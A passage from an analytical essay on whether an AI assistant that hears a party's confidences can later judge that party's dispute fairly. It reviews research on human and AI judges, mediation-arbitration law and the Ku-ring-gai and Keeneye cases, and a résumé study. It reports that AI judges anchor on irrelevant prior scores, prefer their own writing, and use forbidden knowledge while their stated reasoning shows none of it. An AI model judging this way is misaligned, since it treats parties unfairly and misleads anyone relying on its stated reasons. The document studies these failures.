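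In a case much like the builder's, a teacher had lost his right arm after a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to set damages for pain, suffering and the loss of the arm. The judge had already presided over failed settlement talks. In one version, the teacher's lawyer had confided during those talks that his client would settle for 175,000 dollars. In another, the lawyer said his client would take no less than 10 million. The judges read a reminder that settlement talks are not admissible evidence, but the low figure still cut the average award by more than half, and the high one nearly tripled it.

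| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges without it | Judges with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand of $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Demand of $10 million | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Privileged talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Result of a police search | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
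| Unlawfully obtained confession | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The averages exaggerate the change in a typical award, because a few very large awards raise them. The median fell only from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand, and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one. The two groups that heard no figure also differed a good deal, though they had read almost the same case. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a low private demand lowers awards and a high one raises them, but not good evidence of how much.

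In another case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him, over breakfast, a producer's credit. Some judges first had to decide whether the studio could use a recording in which he admitted to a lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. This privileged conversation is more like the doubtful invoice, because it bears on whether the claim is sound. Of the 24 judges who ruled that the recording was privileged, only 29.2% found for the consultant, compared with 25% of the 12 who allowed it as evidence, so excluding it made no detectable difference. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case.

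In another case, a drug offender had cooperated with prosecutors, who agreed not to use what he told them against him but then tried to do so at sentencing. Thirteen judges refused to let them, but only six of those thirteen gave him the minimum sentence. In the comparison group, every judge gave the minimum except one, who went below it.

The judges did ignore two kinds of information. Those who knew that a car search had turned up drugs and a murder weapon were about as likely as the others to think that the police had good grounds for the search. A robbery suspect's confession, which the police obtained after refusing him a lawyer, barely changed the conviction rate, even though it included a detail that the police had not told him. A small effect is still possible. With so few judges, the search experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage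 points.

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains this pattern, since judges presumably take legal privilege just as seriously. They tentatively suggest that judges are better at ignoring information when a higher court is likely to review the decision. Judges may also assess searches by rules of thumb that leave little room for other influences. If that is right, confidential information, like self-preference, should do more harm on questions that call for judgment than on simple checks.

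All these cases were hypothetical and short. A real judge would have far more evidence to weigh against a single remark, and perhaps a stronger motive to follow the rules.

### An irrelevant earlier score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence on AI judges. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance. The texts were split equally among summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. In the baseline condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the main comparison, the prompt also said that the text was a revision, which attempt it was and what score it had received before. The researchers had picked that score at random from below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

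Of 192,000 calls to the models, about 185,000 returned usable scores. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the metadata was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. The effect was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B and undetectable for Llama 3.1 8B.

Code review was the least affected category, with an average drop of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for each of the others. Ease of checking doesn't seem to explain why judges resisted irrelevant information there, because factual answers are also easy to check and had the largest drop.

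When the researchers looked more closely at GPT-4.1 scoring one piece of creative writing, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. That looks more like marking down work that has already failed once than drifting towards a number, so "anchoring" may not be quite the right word. On a summary, however, a lower earlier score did lead to a lower new one. The experiment can't completely isolate the effect of the score, because the metadata also gave an attempt number.

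A judge might drift towards 60,000, or it might treat any willingness to settle as a sign of a weak claim. In the second case, the builder could lose nearly as much by saying he would accept 95,000.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a warning. They told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, and not to let the metadata influence its judgment. On the one summary used for this test, the metadata lowered the score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. The size of the earlier score no longer affected the new score, but the presence of the metadata still did. The drop was larger, at 0.63 points, when the model analysed each criterion before scoring.

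The same warning worked better when the judge had to choose a category. GPT-4.1 checked 219 items from a company's messaging campaigns for compliance with its rules, with or without a wrong earlier verdict in the metadata. Without the warning, the wrong verdict reduced accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the verdict was there. The warning was less effective on another 222 items, which an older system really had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 30% of those errors when it could not see the old verdict and 23% when it could.

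Other research on anchoring in models is also mixed. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), some experiments found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchoring, while another found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were told to ignore the anchor.

An earlier score is an opinion about the text, whereas the builder's remark about the invoice is evidence from the person best placed to know. A judge also has some reason to consider an earlier evaluation unless it is told not to, and the prompts presented the random scores as genuine. The experiment shows that one irrelevant line in the context can shift a verdict and that a warning may not undo the effect, but it doesn't show how strongly something said in confidence would influence the judge.

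### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

There seems to be no published experiment in which a model is given a party's confidential information, or evidence excluded by a court, and must then rule without using it. The closest test concerns facts that models learned in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions about events that had already happened. The models had probably learned some of the outcomes in training, while the other events happened after their training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023.

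If the models could disregard what they had learned in training, they should have forecast events covered in their training data about as well as events that weren't. They did better on the covered events, and the instruction to disregard that information removed only 48% of the difference. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections.

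The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They measured error as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a perfect score is 0. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, had an error of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, had an error of 0.204. The two models did about equally well on events that neither model's training data covered.

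About 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cut-off date, yet the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. Models trained specifically to reason made the fewest such references and had the largest remaining gaps. A builder who searched a judge's reasons for signs of what he had told the judge in confidence might likewise find none, even if it had affected the award.

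A remark in the model's context may be easier to disregard than a fact learned in training, because the model can identify exactly which sentence to ignore, or harder, because the sentence is still in the context. Better instructions help models disregard facts from training to some extent, but *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), which proposes one such method, warns that the method "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

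Telling a model to ignore something by name might make it more prominent. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that an instruction not to mention a concept could make it more available to a model, especially when a long or related passage followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a milder result. A forbidden concept remained detectable in the models' internal activity, but less so than one the prompt openly mentioned. Some trace is unavoidable because a model has to read the word to follow the instruction, but it doesn't necessarily change the verdict.

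There is also evidence that models can disregard things that sway people. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an invented war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, which was legally irrelevant, influenced the judges but not GPT-4o. This is encouraging, but sympathy is easier to recognise as irrelevant than an admission about the claim itself. Other models may also behave differently, as *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found when it tested several on a judging experiment.

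Warnings seem to work better when they give the judge a reason to distrust the information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026), four models checked whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it had only the documents, but just one when it also had a record that wrongly listed the old standards as current. After a true warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught most of the outdated citations that the record had made them miss, but Gemma 4 26B did not. The warning also brought back some false alarms.

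Research on jurors points the same way. Wistrich and colleagues reviewed it and concluded that people are most likely to succeed in ignoring information when something has cast doubt on it. This is a problem for information given in confidence. The builder's remark about the invoice is credible because it goes against his own interest, so no one could honestly warn the judge to distrust it, and the judge would have to disregard a remark it believed.

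Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a judge the same claim and reply in three versions: without the builder's remark about settling, with it, and with it plus an instruction to disregard it. They would compare the awards rather than the stated reasons. A higher award in the third version than in the first would mean that the judge had overcorrected, as mock jurors sometimes do. Changing the builder's figure from 60,000 to 95,000 would show whether the judge moves the award towards that figure or penalises any willingness to settle.

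### Why parties confide in an intermediary

Parties confide in a neutral because secrecy can leave both of them worse off. A buyer with a deadline and a seller who wants a quick sale would both gain from an early closing date, but neither wants to admit to being in a hurry while they are still negotiating the price.

In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested a model as the intermediary. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of an invented web domain. For some pairs, their agreement was final. For the others, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and in confidence, and used both interviews to draft a new agreement. The new agreement took effect only if both accepted it.

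Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposals left the price unchanged in 73 pairs. They mostly added terms on matters that few of the original agreements covered, such as payment dates and the transfer of the domain. People who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for the others.

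Yang and Nyarko explain that the parties are willing to talk because they have already agreed on a price. Before the price is fixed, a seller who learns of the buyer's deadline can hold out for more. Afterwards, the buyer can mention the deadline safely, because the first agreement stands unless both sides prefer the new one.

The 87% is an acceptance rate and doesn't show how candid participants were, and the experiment did not test whether the new terms had any practical value. Pairs without the intermediary had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention of being interviewed. The researchers also told participants that they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, which probably made it safer to talk than in a real dispute. Even a model that never quotes an interview may reveal something from it, since a sudden proposal to close early suggests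 that somebody is in a hurry.

### The candour lost if the intermediary later ruled

The system in this experiment proposed terms but never ruled, and no group dealt with a model that would. If the system could rule, the parties would lose both of their protections: the agreed price to fall back on and the right to refuse.

Suppose the builder and the owner have already settled for 80,000 dollars. The builder can tell an intermediary that he has wages to pay on Friday, and the intermediary might propose that he take 78,000 on Thursday instead. If he doesn't like that, he keeps the 80,000. But if the dispute is still open and the same system will decide it, the judge learns from his remark that he is desperate for money, and he can't refuse the award.

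A builder who understood this would hide his weak points. He might also bluff by telling the assistant that he would never accept less than the full 100,000, because the high settlement demand nearly tripled the human judges' average award. Wistrich and colleagues advise parties who negotiate in front of their own trial judge to be cautious or strategic. They conclude that a judge can encourage candour in settlement talks only by declining to try the case if the talks fail.

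Parties would still confide some things, because confiding also gets them better help. In the earlier example, the remark about 60,000 cost the builder 10,000 dollars once the judge ruled. If one dispute in four reaches a ruling, the expected cost is 2,500 dollars, and confiding still makes sense for him if frank advice is worth more than that. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning suggests that parties would first stop sharing whatever could hurt them most in a ruling.

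Unfortunately, those are often the facts a helper most needs. An assistant that knows about the doubtful invoice can tell the builder to find the delivery note or drop the item. If it doesn't know, it will include the invoice in the claim, which is worse for both the builder and the tribunal.

The loss would also affect some parties more than others. A company with lawyers would know to take its private questions elsewhere, but a builder working alone might confide in the assistant before learning who the judge will be. That happened here, because the parties chose an AI judge only after the assistant had drafted the claim. Promising the builder that the judge will disregard his remarks would do little to make him candid again, since neither he nor the owner could check that it had. They could more easily verify that the judge never received the conversation.

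## What mediation and arbitration rules require of a neutral who changes roles

Human mediators have long ruled on disputes after hearing each side's secrets. Legislatures have written rules for this practice, and courts have decided what happens when someone overlooks them. The builder's assistant is closely comparable to these mediators in the confidences it heard. The comparison is weaker on loyalty, because a mediator helps both sides and the assistant helped only one.

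### From private talks to a binding award

In mediation, a neutral person helps the parties reach an agreement but can't impose one. Mediation often starts with a joint meeting where each side gives its account. The mediator may then see each side alone, in a caucus, to ask what it really needs and to carry offers back and forth. If the builder and the owner agree on a sum, they sign a contract for it. If not, the mediator leaves and the dispute remains unresolved.

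In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to accept the neutral's decision. Each side submits its case and evidence, and the other side can see and answer them. The arbitrator then issues an award, which a court will enforce much as it would a judgment. Unlike a mediator, who talks privately with one party in a caucus, an arbitrator may not discuss the case with one party in the other's absence.

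Med-arb combines mediation and arbitration, and the case ends if the parties settle everything in the mediation. Limbury (2010), an Australian mediator and arbitrator, explains that if they settle only some issues, the neutral becomes the arbitrator and decides the rest. With the parties' consent, the neutral can also turn a full settlement into an award, which is easier to enforce abroad than a contract. To make such an award possible, Limbury advises formally opening the case as an arbitration, because parties who have already settled no longer have a dispute for an arbitrator to decide.

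In arb-med, the hearing comes before the mediation. In arb-med-arb, an arbitrator pauses the hearing to mediate and resumes it if the talks fail.

A neutral in a construction dispute may well have to issue a ruling. *Arbitration, Mediation, and Mixed Modes* (Stipanowich, 2021) cites a study of four kinds of international arbitration in which parties settled or withdrew nearly 90% of the hospitality and travel cases but only 40% of the construction cases.

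### Why many neutrals refuse the double role

One side cannot test or answer what the other says in a caucus. The American Arbitration Association's *Single-Neutral Dual-Role Processes*, a 2025 guide for neutrals, warns that such information may affect a later ruling, consciously or unconsciously. The information may also be irrelevant to the issues that decide the case. The experiments on human judges suggest that this worry is justified, at least for settlement figures.

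Parties also become guarded when the mediator may later rule on their dispute, and some will use the caucus to argue their case to the future arbitrator.

The mediator's power to rule can also put pressure on the parties to settle, even if the mediator doesn't intend it. The builder can ignore an ordinary mediator's remark that 75,000 dollars sounds fair, but if the same person will decide the case next week, the remark sounds like a preview of the award, or a warning. The builder may then accept a sum he would otherwise have refused, because he thinks he has already lost or is afraid of seeming stubborn.

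Mediating and arbitrating also take different skills, and the losing party may cite the private meetings to challenge the award. The American Arbitration Association says that having one person do both is not widely accepted in the United States, and that the move from mediator to arbitrator causes the most concern.

### The case for keeping one neutral

The same guide begins with a case in which an arbitrator would find it awkward to refuse to mediate. She has heard four days of evidence in a ten-day hearing when the lawyers say their clients would like to settle. She offers to help them find a mediator, but they want her to do it. A new mediator would need time and fees to learn what she already knows, and by then the parties might no longer want to settle. Both sides trust her after watching her run the hearing, and they say she can decide the case fairly if the talks fail.

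Defenders of med-arb question why a mediator should refuse to arbitrate the same dispute if the parties want her to. They argue that arbitration exists only because the parties agreed to it, so the parties should be free to design it. The parties may care more about a quick and final result than about a risk their lawyers have explained to them. Bringing in a second neutral would also give one more person access to their business secrets.

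Stipanowich adds that attitudes toward the double role in the United States and many other countries rest on perceived risks, because there are few reliable accounts of what happens in practice. He sees emerging evidence that it can work in suitable disputes. Countries differ widely, from China, where the role has roots in tradition, to Brazil, which has legislated against it.

Using a single neutral saves the time a second one would need to learn the case. That is a lot of time after four days of testimony, but in a payment dispute with one contract and a dozen invoices, a newcomer could read the file in an afternoon. The argument that the parties chose the arrangement also has limits. It works well for two companies whose lawyers arranged the procedure beforehand, but not for a builder who confided in his AI assistant before he knew that the same model would judge him.

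### Consent, second consent and disclosure

Nearly everyone agrees that the parties must consent, and most rules require consent in writing. The American Arbitration Association also requires it to be informed. The neutral should first ask herself whether she could still decide on the evidence alone after hearing the parties' confidences, and decline if she could not. She should then explain the risks to the parties and their lawyers. A mediator who becomes an arbitrator should also disclose any links to the parties again, since some people think mediators have less to disclose.

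In New South Wales, section 27D of the *Commercial Arbitration Act 2010* allows an arbitrator to mediate if the arbitration agreement provides for it or each party consents in writing. What a party tells the arbitrator in a private meeting is confidential unless that party or the arbitration agreement allows disclosure. If the mediation fails, the arbitrator may resume the arbitration only if every party consents in writing at or after the end of the mediation. Without that consent, the arbitrator's appointment ends and the parties need a replacement. Before resuming, the arbitrator must tell the other parties any of the confidential information that he or she considers material to the case.

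Hong Kong and Singapore require disclosure but not a second consent to resume the arbitration. Section 33 of the *Hong Kong Arbitration Ordinance* lets an arbitrator mediate with the parties' written consent, and suspends the arbitration in the meantime. If the mediation fails, the arbitrator must disclose the material confidences before resuming the arbitration. A party can end the mediation by withdrawing its consent, but it can't object to the arbitrator solely because they acted as mediator. Section 17 of Singapore's *International Arbitration Act 1994* is almost the same.

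Those two sections concern an arbitrator who mediates partway through a case. Section 16(3) of the Singapore Act applies when the parties have agreed from the start that a mediator will become the arbitrator. It bars the same objection but doesn't itself require any disclosure. The Kluwer Mediation Blog's *What legislation applies to med-arb in Hong Kong* (2013) describes a similar split in Hong Kong law, with section 32(3) covering mediators who become arbitrators (med-arb) and section 33 covering arbitrators who mediate partway through (arb-med-arb). So it is less clear what a mediator who wasn't already the arbitrator must disclose when taking on that role.

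The American Health Law Association's *Guidelines for Med-Arb and Arb-Med* take nearly the opposite approach to confidences. A med-arb agreement must state that the award may be based on information from the mediation. The parties must also give up the right to contest the award because of private communications in caucuses. The neutral may hold only one role at a time, and the agreement must specify when the role changes. The association may refuse to administer a case if the agreement doesn't comply.

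| Rules | First consent | Second consent before ruling | Private information from the mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales, section 27D | In writing or in the arbitration agreement | Required, in writing | Arbitrator must disclose what is material |
| Hong Kong, section 33 | In writing | Not required | Arbitrator must disclose what is material |
| Singapore, section 17 | In writing | Not required | Arbitrator must disclose what is material |
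| American Health Law Association | In the med-arb agreement | Not required | May support the award, with no duty to disclose it |

Suppose the builder and the owner pause an arbitration to mediate, the builder tells the arbitrator in a caucus about the doubtful invoice and the 60,000 dollars, and the talks fail. In New South Wales, the builder can refuse the second consent and get an arbitrator who knows neither fact. In Hong Kong or Singapore he can't, and the arbitrator will almost certainly have to tell the owner about the invoice. Under the American guidelines, the arbitrator could reduce the award because of the invoice without mentioning it to the owner.

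Disclosure protects the owner, who can then answer the information or use it, but it breaks the builder's confidence. An arbitrator could also reasonably withhold the 60,000 dollar figure as immaterial, since it has no bearing on the debt, yet knowing it could still lead the arbitrator to lower the award. The builder can avoid these problems only by refusing the second consent.

A neutral's duty to disclose also discourages parties from confiding. Wolters Kluwer's *Arb-med procedures and enforcement in Hong Kong* predicts that arbitrators there will prefer an evaluative style of mediation, in which the neutral gives an opinion on the case, to one that relies on private talks. The neutral would then learn fewer secrets, but the parties would probably feel more pressure to settle, because they would hear the opinion from the person who will later rule.

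The American guidelines mainly protect the award, but the parties at least learn from the agreement that what they say in mediation may count against them.

### Ku-ring-gai Council v Ichor Constructions

The New South Wales Court of Appeal's judgment in *Ku-ring-gai Council v Ichor Constructions Pty Ltd* (2019) shows how much can depend on the second consent. In March 2018 an arbitrator heard a construction dispute between the council, a local authority in Sydney, and Ichor Constructions. On the twelfth and last day of the hearing, he asked whether he might suggest a settlement, but only "under the cloak of mediation". He remembered that this required written consent, so the council's barrister wrote one out by hand, citing section 27D, and both sides signed it.

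Everyone then moved to a less formal room. The arbitrator said that the case had become too complex for the money involved, that each side faced significant risks, and that he would need months to decide. He proposed that both sides drop their claims and bear their own costs. He added that the proposal was not a hint about how he would decide. Both sides rejected it, went back to the hearing room and finished their closing arguments that afternoon without anyone mentioning a second consent.

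Eight days later, Ichor's solicitors wrote that their client did not agree to his continuing, and that his appointment had therefore ended. The council went to court to keep him.

The council argued, among other things, that one brief proposal hardly amounted to mediation. The judge disagreed because the parties had signed up for a mediation and believed they were in one, and because a test based on how far the talks had gone would leave nobody sure when the second consent was necessary. The council also pointed out that Ichor's barrister had carried on with the hearing, but the Act requires express consent in writing. Nor had Ichor waived its right to object, since under the Act a party can waive an objection only if it knows about the breach, and Ichor's principal had not known that the second consent was necessary.

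In February 2019 the Court of Appeal dismissed the council's application because the Act makes the judge's decision final. Chief Justice Bathurst added that the council's arguments had little merit. The parties needed a new arbitrator. According to the council, each had already spent more than $500,000 on the earlier hearing.

The arbitrator had put his proposal to both sides together, and the judgment records no private meeting, so he probably knew neither side's secrets. But the Chief Justice's reasons for the formality also included the views a mediator may have expressed on the merits, and this one had at least told both sides that they could lose. The rule let Ichor reconsider whether to keep him as arbitrator after hearing that. It would also let a party that expects to lose end a nearly finished arbitration, and the other side would share the cost. Written consent from both sides after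 the talks broke down would have prevented the dispute, though either side could have refused to give it.

### Gao Haiyan v Keeneye

In the second case, a couple, Gao Haiyan and Xie Heping, had signed over their shares in a company with a stake in a Chinese coal mine. They later brought an arbitration in Xi'an against Keeneye Holdings and another buyer to undo the transfer, arguing that the buyers had taken advantage of them by acquiring the shares at far too low a price while the couple were in detention.

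According to *The Public Policy Exception in Hong Kong*, a 2013 law journal article, two men then set out to convey a settlement proposal under which the buyers would pay the couple 250 million yuan. One was the arbitrator the couple had nominated. The other was Pan Junxin, the secretary general of the Xi'an Arbitration Commission, who was not on the tribunal. They bypassed the buyers' lawyers and met Zeng Wei, who was connected with the buyers, for dinner at the Shangri-La hotel, where they asked him to "work on" the buyers. Zeng later testified that Pan told him the tribunal would uphold the share transfer, with the buyers paying the 250 million.

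The buyers refused. The tribunal then cancelled the transfer and made a non-binding recommendation that the couple pay the buyers 50 million yuan.

A court in Xi'an declined to set the award aside, and the couple asked the Hong Kong courts to enforce it. In April 2011, Mr Justice Reyes refused. He thought a fair-minded observer would see a real risk that the tribunal was biased, though he did not find that it actually was. The two men had behaved more like advocates for the proposal than like neutral mediators, and the award was very different from what they had proposed. He excused the buyers for not complaining during the arbitration, because a complaint might have turned the tribunal against them and, under the commission's rules, Pan himself would have ruled on it.

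In December 2011 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the decision. Wolters Kluwer reports that the court gave two main reasons. The buyers had waived their objection by keeping it "up their sleeve" until they lost, and the dinner did not create an appearance of bias serious enough to offend Hong Kong's basic ideas of justice, given how people normally conduct mediation in Xi'an and the local court's approval of the award. *The Public Policy Exception in Hong Kong* reads the judgment more strictly, as requiring proof of actual bias.

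Gu and Zhang report in *The Keeneye Case* (2012) criticism that the court had lowered its standards too far to protect the cross-border system for enforcing awards. They also credit the case with speeding up reform of mainland China's med-arb rules.

Under the Xi'an rules, a party that stays silent waives any objection it knew or should have known about. The New South Wales Act requires actual knowledge, and it follows an international model whose drafters deliberately removed the words "ought to have known". Ichor could therefore object after the hearing, while Keeneye could not. Under the stricter rule, a party that feels pressure from a mediator must say so while that person, or a colleague, still has the power to decide its case, and a party under real pressure is the least likely to do so.

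### Four changes to the procedure

Instead of regulating the neutral's return, the parties can change the procedure so that less goes wrong when the neutral rules.

The parties can do without caucuses and meet the neutral only together, so that each side hears and can answer everything the other tells the neutral. But they then lose the candor of private talks. The builder won't mention 60,000 dollars with the owner across the table. The neutral's opinions also still carry the same weight, as they did in the Ku-ring-gai case.

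Bringing in a different neutral to arbitrate protects confidences better, provided that the mediator passes nothing on. The parties can speak freely to a mediator who has no power over them. However, they must pay a second fee and allow time for the arbitrator to learn the case. Some parties wait until the mediation is over to decide whether to use a different neutral, which gives them much the same protection as the second consent in New South Wales.

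In arb-med, the arbitrator can hear the case, write the award and seal it before the mediation starts. The award takes effect, unchanged, only if the parties don't settle, so nothing said in the mediation can influence it. The American Health Law Association requires an arb-med agreement to state whether the arbitrator will write and seal the award before mediating. If the arbitrator won't, the agreement must contain the same warning and waiver as a med-arb agreement.

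A sealed award has its own drawbacks. The parties pay for a full hearing even if they settle an hour later. The mediator also knows what is in the envelope and may unintentionally look pained when the builder turns down a good offer. And because the award is written before the mediation, it can't reflect anything disclosed there, including corrections. If the builder admits in the mediation that the invoice is doubtful, the envelope may already hold an award that includes it.

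In last-offer arbitration, each side names a final figure if the mediation fails, and the neutral, now the arbitrator, must pick one of the two. In theory this makes both sides more reasonable, because an extreme figure is likely to lose. It also prevents the arbitrator from adjusting an award by a few thousand dollars to favor one side.

It does not make bias harmless, though. Suppose again that the evidence supports 90,000 dollars, but the private figure of 60,000 has lowered the arbitrator's estimate to 80,000. The arbitrator picks the offer closer to that estimate.

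| Builder's offer | Owner's offer | Award without the drift | Award with the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | $55,000 | $95,000 | $95,000 |
| $95,000 | $75,000 | $95,000 | $75,000 |

The midpoint of the first pair of offers is 75,000 dollars. Both estimates are above it, so the drift makes no difference. The midpoint of the second pair is 85,000 dollars, and there the drift costs the builder 20,000 dollars, twice what he would lose if the arbitrator could name any figure. Last-offer arbitration therefore makes distortions rarer but larger, and they occur when the two offers are close enough for the arbitrator's estimate to fall near the midpoint.

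### How the prospect of a ruling changes behaviour

*Third-Party Intervention* (McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt, 1987) reports a field experiment with real disputes at a community mediation centre. Some parties had mediation only. Others knew that if mediation failed, the mediator would impose a decision, and a third group knew that a different person would do so. During the sessions, parties whose mediator could impose a decision were less hostile and did more to solve the problem than parties who had mediation only. The third group fell in between.

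This is good evidence that the double role doesn't ruin mediation. It is weaker evidence that parties stay candid, because people can be polite and constructive in front of a future judge while hiding their weak points. Problem-solving normally involves revealing something, so the parties can't have withheld everything. But parties to a community dispute may also have fewer secrets worth keeping than a contractor does, and less practice at keeping them.

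Conlon, Moon and Ng (2002), in *Putting the Cart Before the Horse*, compared med-arb with arb-med in simulated disputes. In arb-med, the third party decided the case first and kept the decision sealed during the mediation. Parties in arb-med settled in mediation more often than those in med-arb, and their settlements were worth more to the two sides combined.

Fear of the envelope could explain why people settled, but it does not as easily explain the larger combined value of their deals. To find better deals, each side has to learn what the other cares about most. Perhaps the parties spoke more freely because nothing they said could affect the ruling any longer. They may also have learned about the dispute during the arbitration stage, before they began to bargain.

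There is less evidence that last-offer arbitration makes parties settle. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1992) had people bargain under different arbitration rules, with no mediator involved. Those facing last-offer arbitration failed to agree at least as often as those facing an arbitrator who could choose any figure.

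Together, the experiments suggest that the prospect of a ruling can help people settle, and that it may help more when the ruling is already fixed. None of them measured whether what the parties said in private influenced a neutral who later ruled.

### Reviewing one's own work

The builder's assistant also wrote the claim, a problem mediators rarely have but accountants know well. The international code of ethics for accountants calls it a self-review threat, the danger that an accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work on which she now relies. Someone who prepared a company's accounts may be slow to find mistakes in them as its auditor. The threat also arises when someone else in her firm did the earlier work, so handing the audit to a colleague doesn't automatically remove it. If the client is a listed company or another body of public interest, the firm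 may not provide a service that might create such a threat to its audit. For other clients, it can sometimes do both jobs if it takes precautions, such as giving the non-audit work to people outside the audit team.

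## Hiring, peer review and arbitration: where the double role already occurs

In hiring, the same AI model may help write an application and then judge it without either side knowing, whereas a mediator who agrees to arbitrate changes roles with the parties' knowledge. An employer who screens applications with GPT-4o usually can't tell which applicants used it to write theirs, and applicants rarely know what the employer uses. Researchers are in the same position when they polish a paper with a model that a referee later asks for an opinion on it. In arbitration, by contrast, one organisation has announced both a system that drafts awards and a tool for trying out a case beforehand using the same reasoning.

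In hiring and peer review, the AI system normally judges the work in a fresh context. The applicant's conversation stays in the applicant's account, so nothing the applicant confided reaches the employer. The remaining concern is that the system's preferences in writing may affect its judgment.

### The résumé experiment

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for self-preference using 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building website. Job seekers had written them before generative AI was widely used.

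The experiment changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. The researchers removed it, gave the rest of the résumé to each of nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Each model then judged whether its own summary or the human-written one for the same candidate was stronger, with the two presented in random order.

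Xu and colleagues report self-preference of 67% to 82% among the larger models. It is easy to take this for the share of comparisons in which a model picked its own summary, but the paper defines it as a gap:

self-preference = chance of picking its own summary − chance of picking the human one

The judge has to pick one of the two, so the chances add up to 100%. GPT-4o's score of 82% is the difference between a 91% chance of picking one and a 9% chance of picking the other. An unbiased judge would score zero.

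| Judge | Self-preference, adjusted for quality | Chance of picking its own summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 56% |

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had no preference.

Before adjustment, eight of the nine models had gaps between 26 and 98 percentage points. The researchers controlled for quality with a regression that held constant measurable features of each summary, such as its length, its tone and how closely it matched the rest of the résumé.

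The regression probably does not remove every real difference in quality. The judge was given only the two summaries, while the model had written its own from the full résumé. In one of the paper's samples, the human summary said the applicant wanted a customer service job that would suit a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's version named a degree, two languages and several past jobs. A careful recruiter who had only those two paragraphs might well choose GPT-4o's. The regression also had little data where the gaps were largest. A gap of 98 points means that the judge preferred the human summary in only about 22 of the 2,245 pairs, too few to show much about what leads it to prefer one.

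Two further checks make it less likely that the models preferred their own summaries simply because those were better. When the models only reworded the human summary, most still preferred their own version, though the gaps were generally smaller. A few stayed above 90 points. The researchers also paid 18 people to compare summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where the human reviewers thought the human-written one was better. Each reviewer saw only 30 pairs, so this check supports the finding but doesn't measure it precisely.

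### Its own text, or any model's

Models varied in how much they preferred their own summaries to those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own summary over GPT-4o's 64% of the time. GPT-4o, judging the same match-up, picked DeepSeek-V3's even more often, about 70% of the time. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek-V3's summaries were good.

After the adjustment for quality, DeepSeek still favoured itself by 12 points over GPT-4o and by 15.5 over Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o leaned towards DeepSeek, and Llama showed little preference. When human ratings were the measure of quality, none of the three showed a significant preference for itself over the other models.

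Each judge compared the human summary only with its own, never with another model's, so a judge that likes any fluent machine-written summary would score as high as one that likes only its own. The experiment lacks the control that Roytburg and colleagues used, and the weak results between models suggest that a good part of the 82% in the main result reflects a general preference for machine-written text.

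An applicant who writes without AI loses out in either case, but the difference matters to an applicant choosing a tool. If the preference is general, any leading model gives most of the advantage, and guessing which one the employer uses adds little. Some of the advantage may also be deserved. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that helped job seekers write their résumés improved the writing and led to more hires.

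### Ten résumés for four interviews

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations, with 30 rounds in each. Every round had five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the judge's own summary. The judge ranked four finalists from these ten entries. Without bias, each kind of summary would get two of the four places on average.

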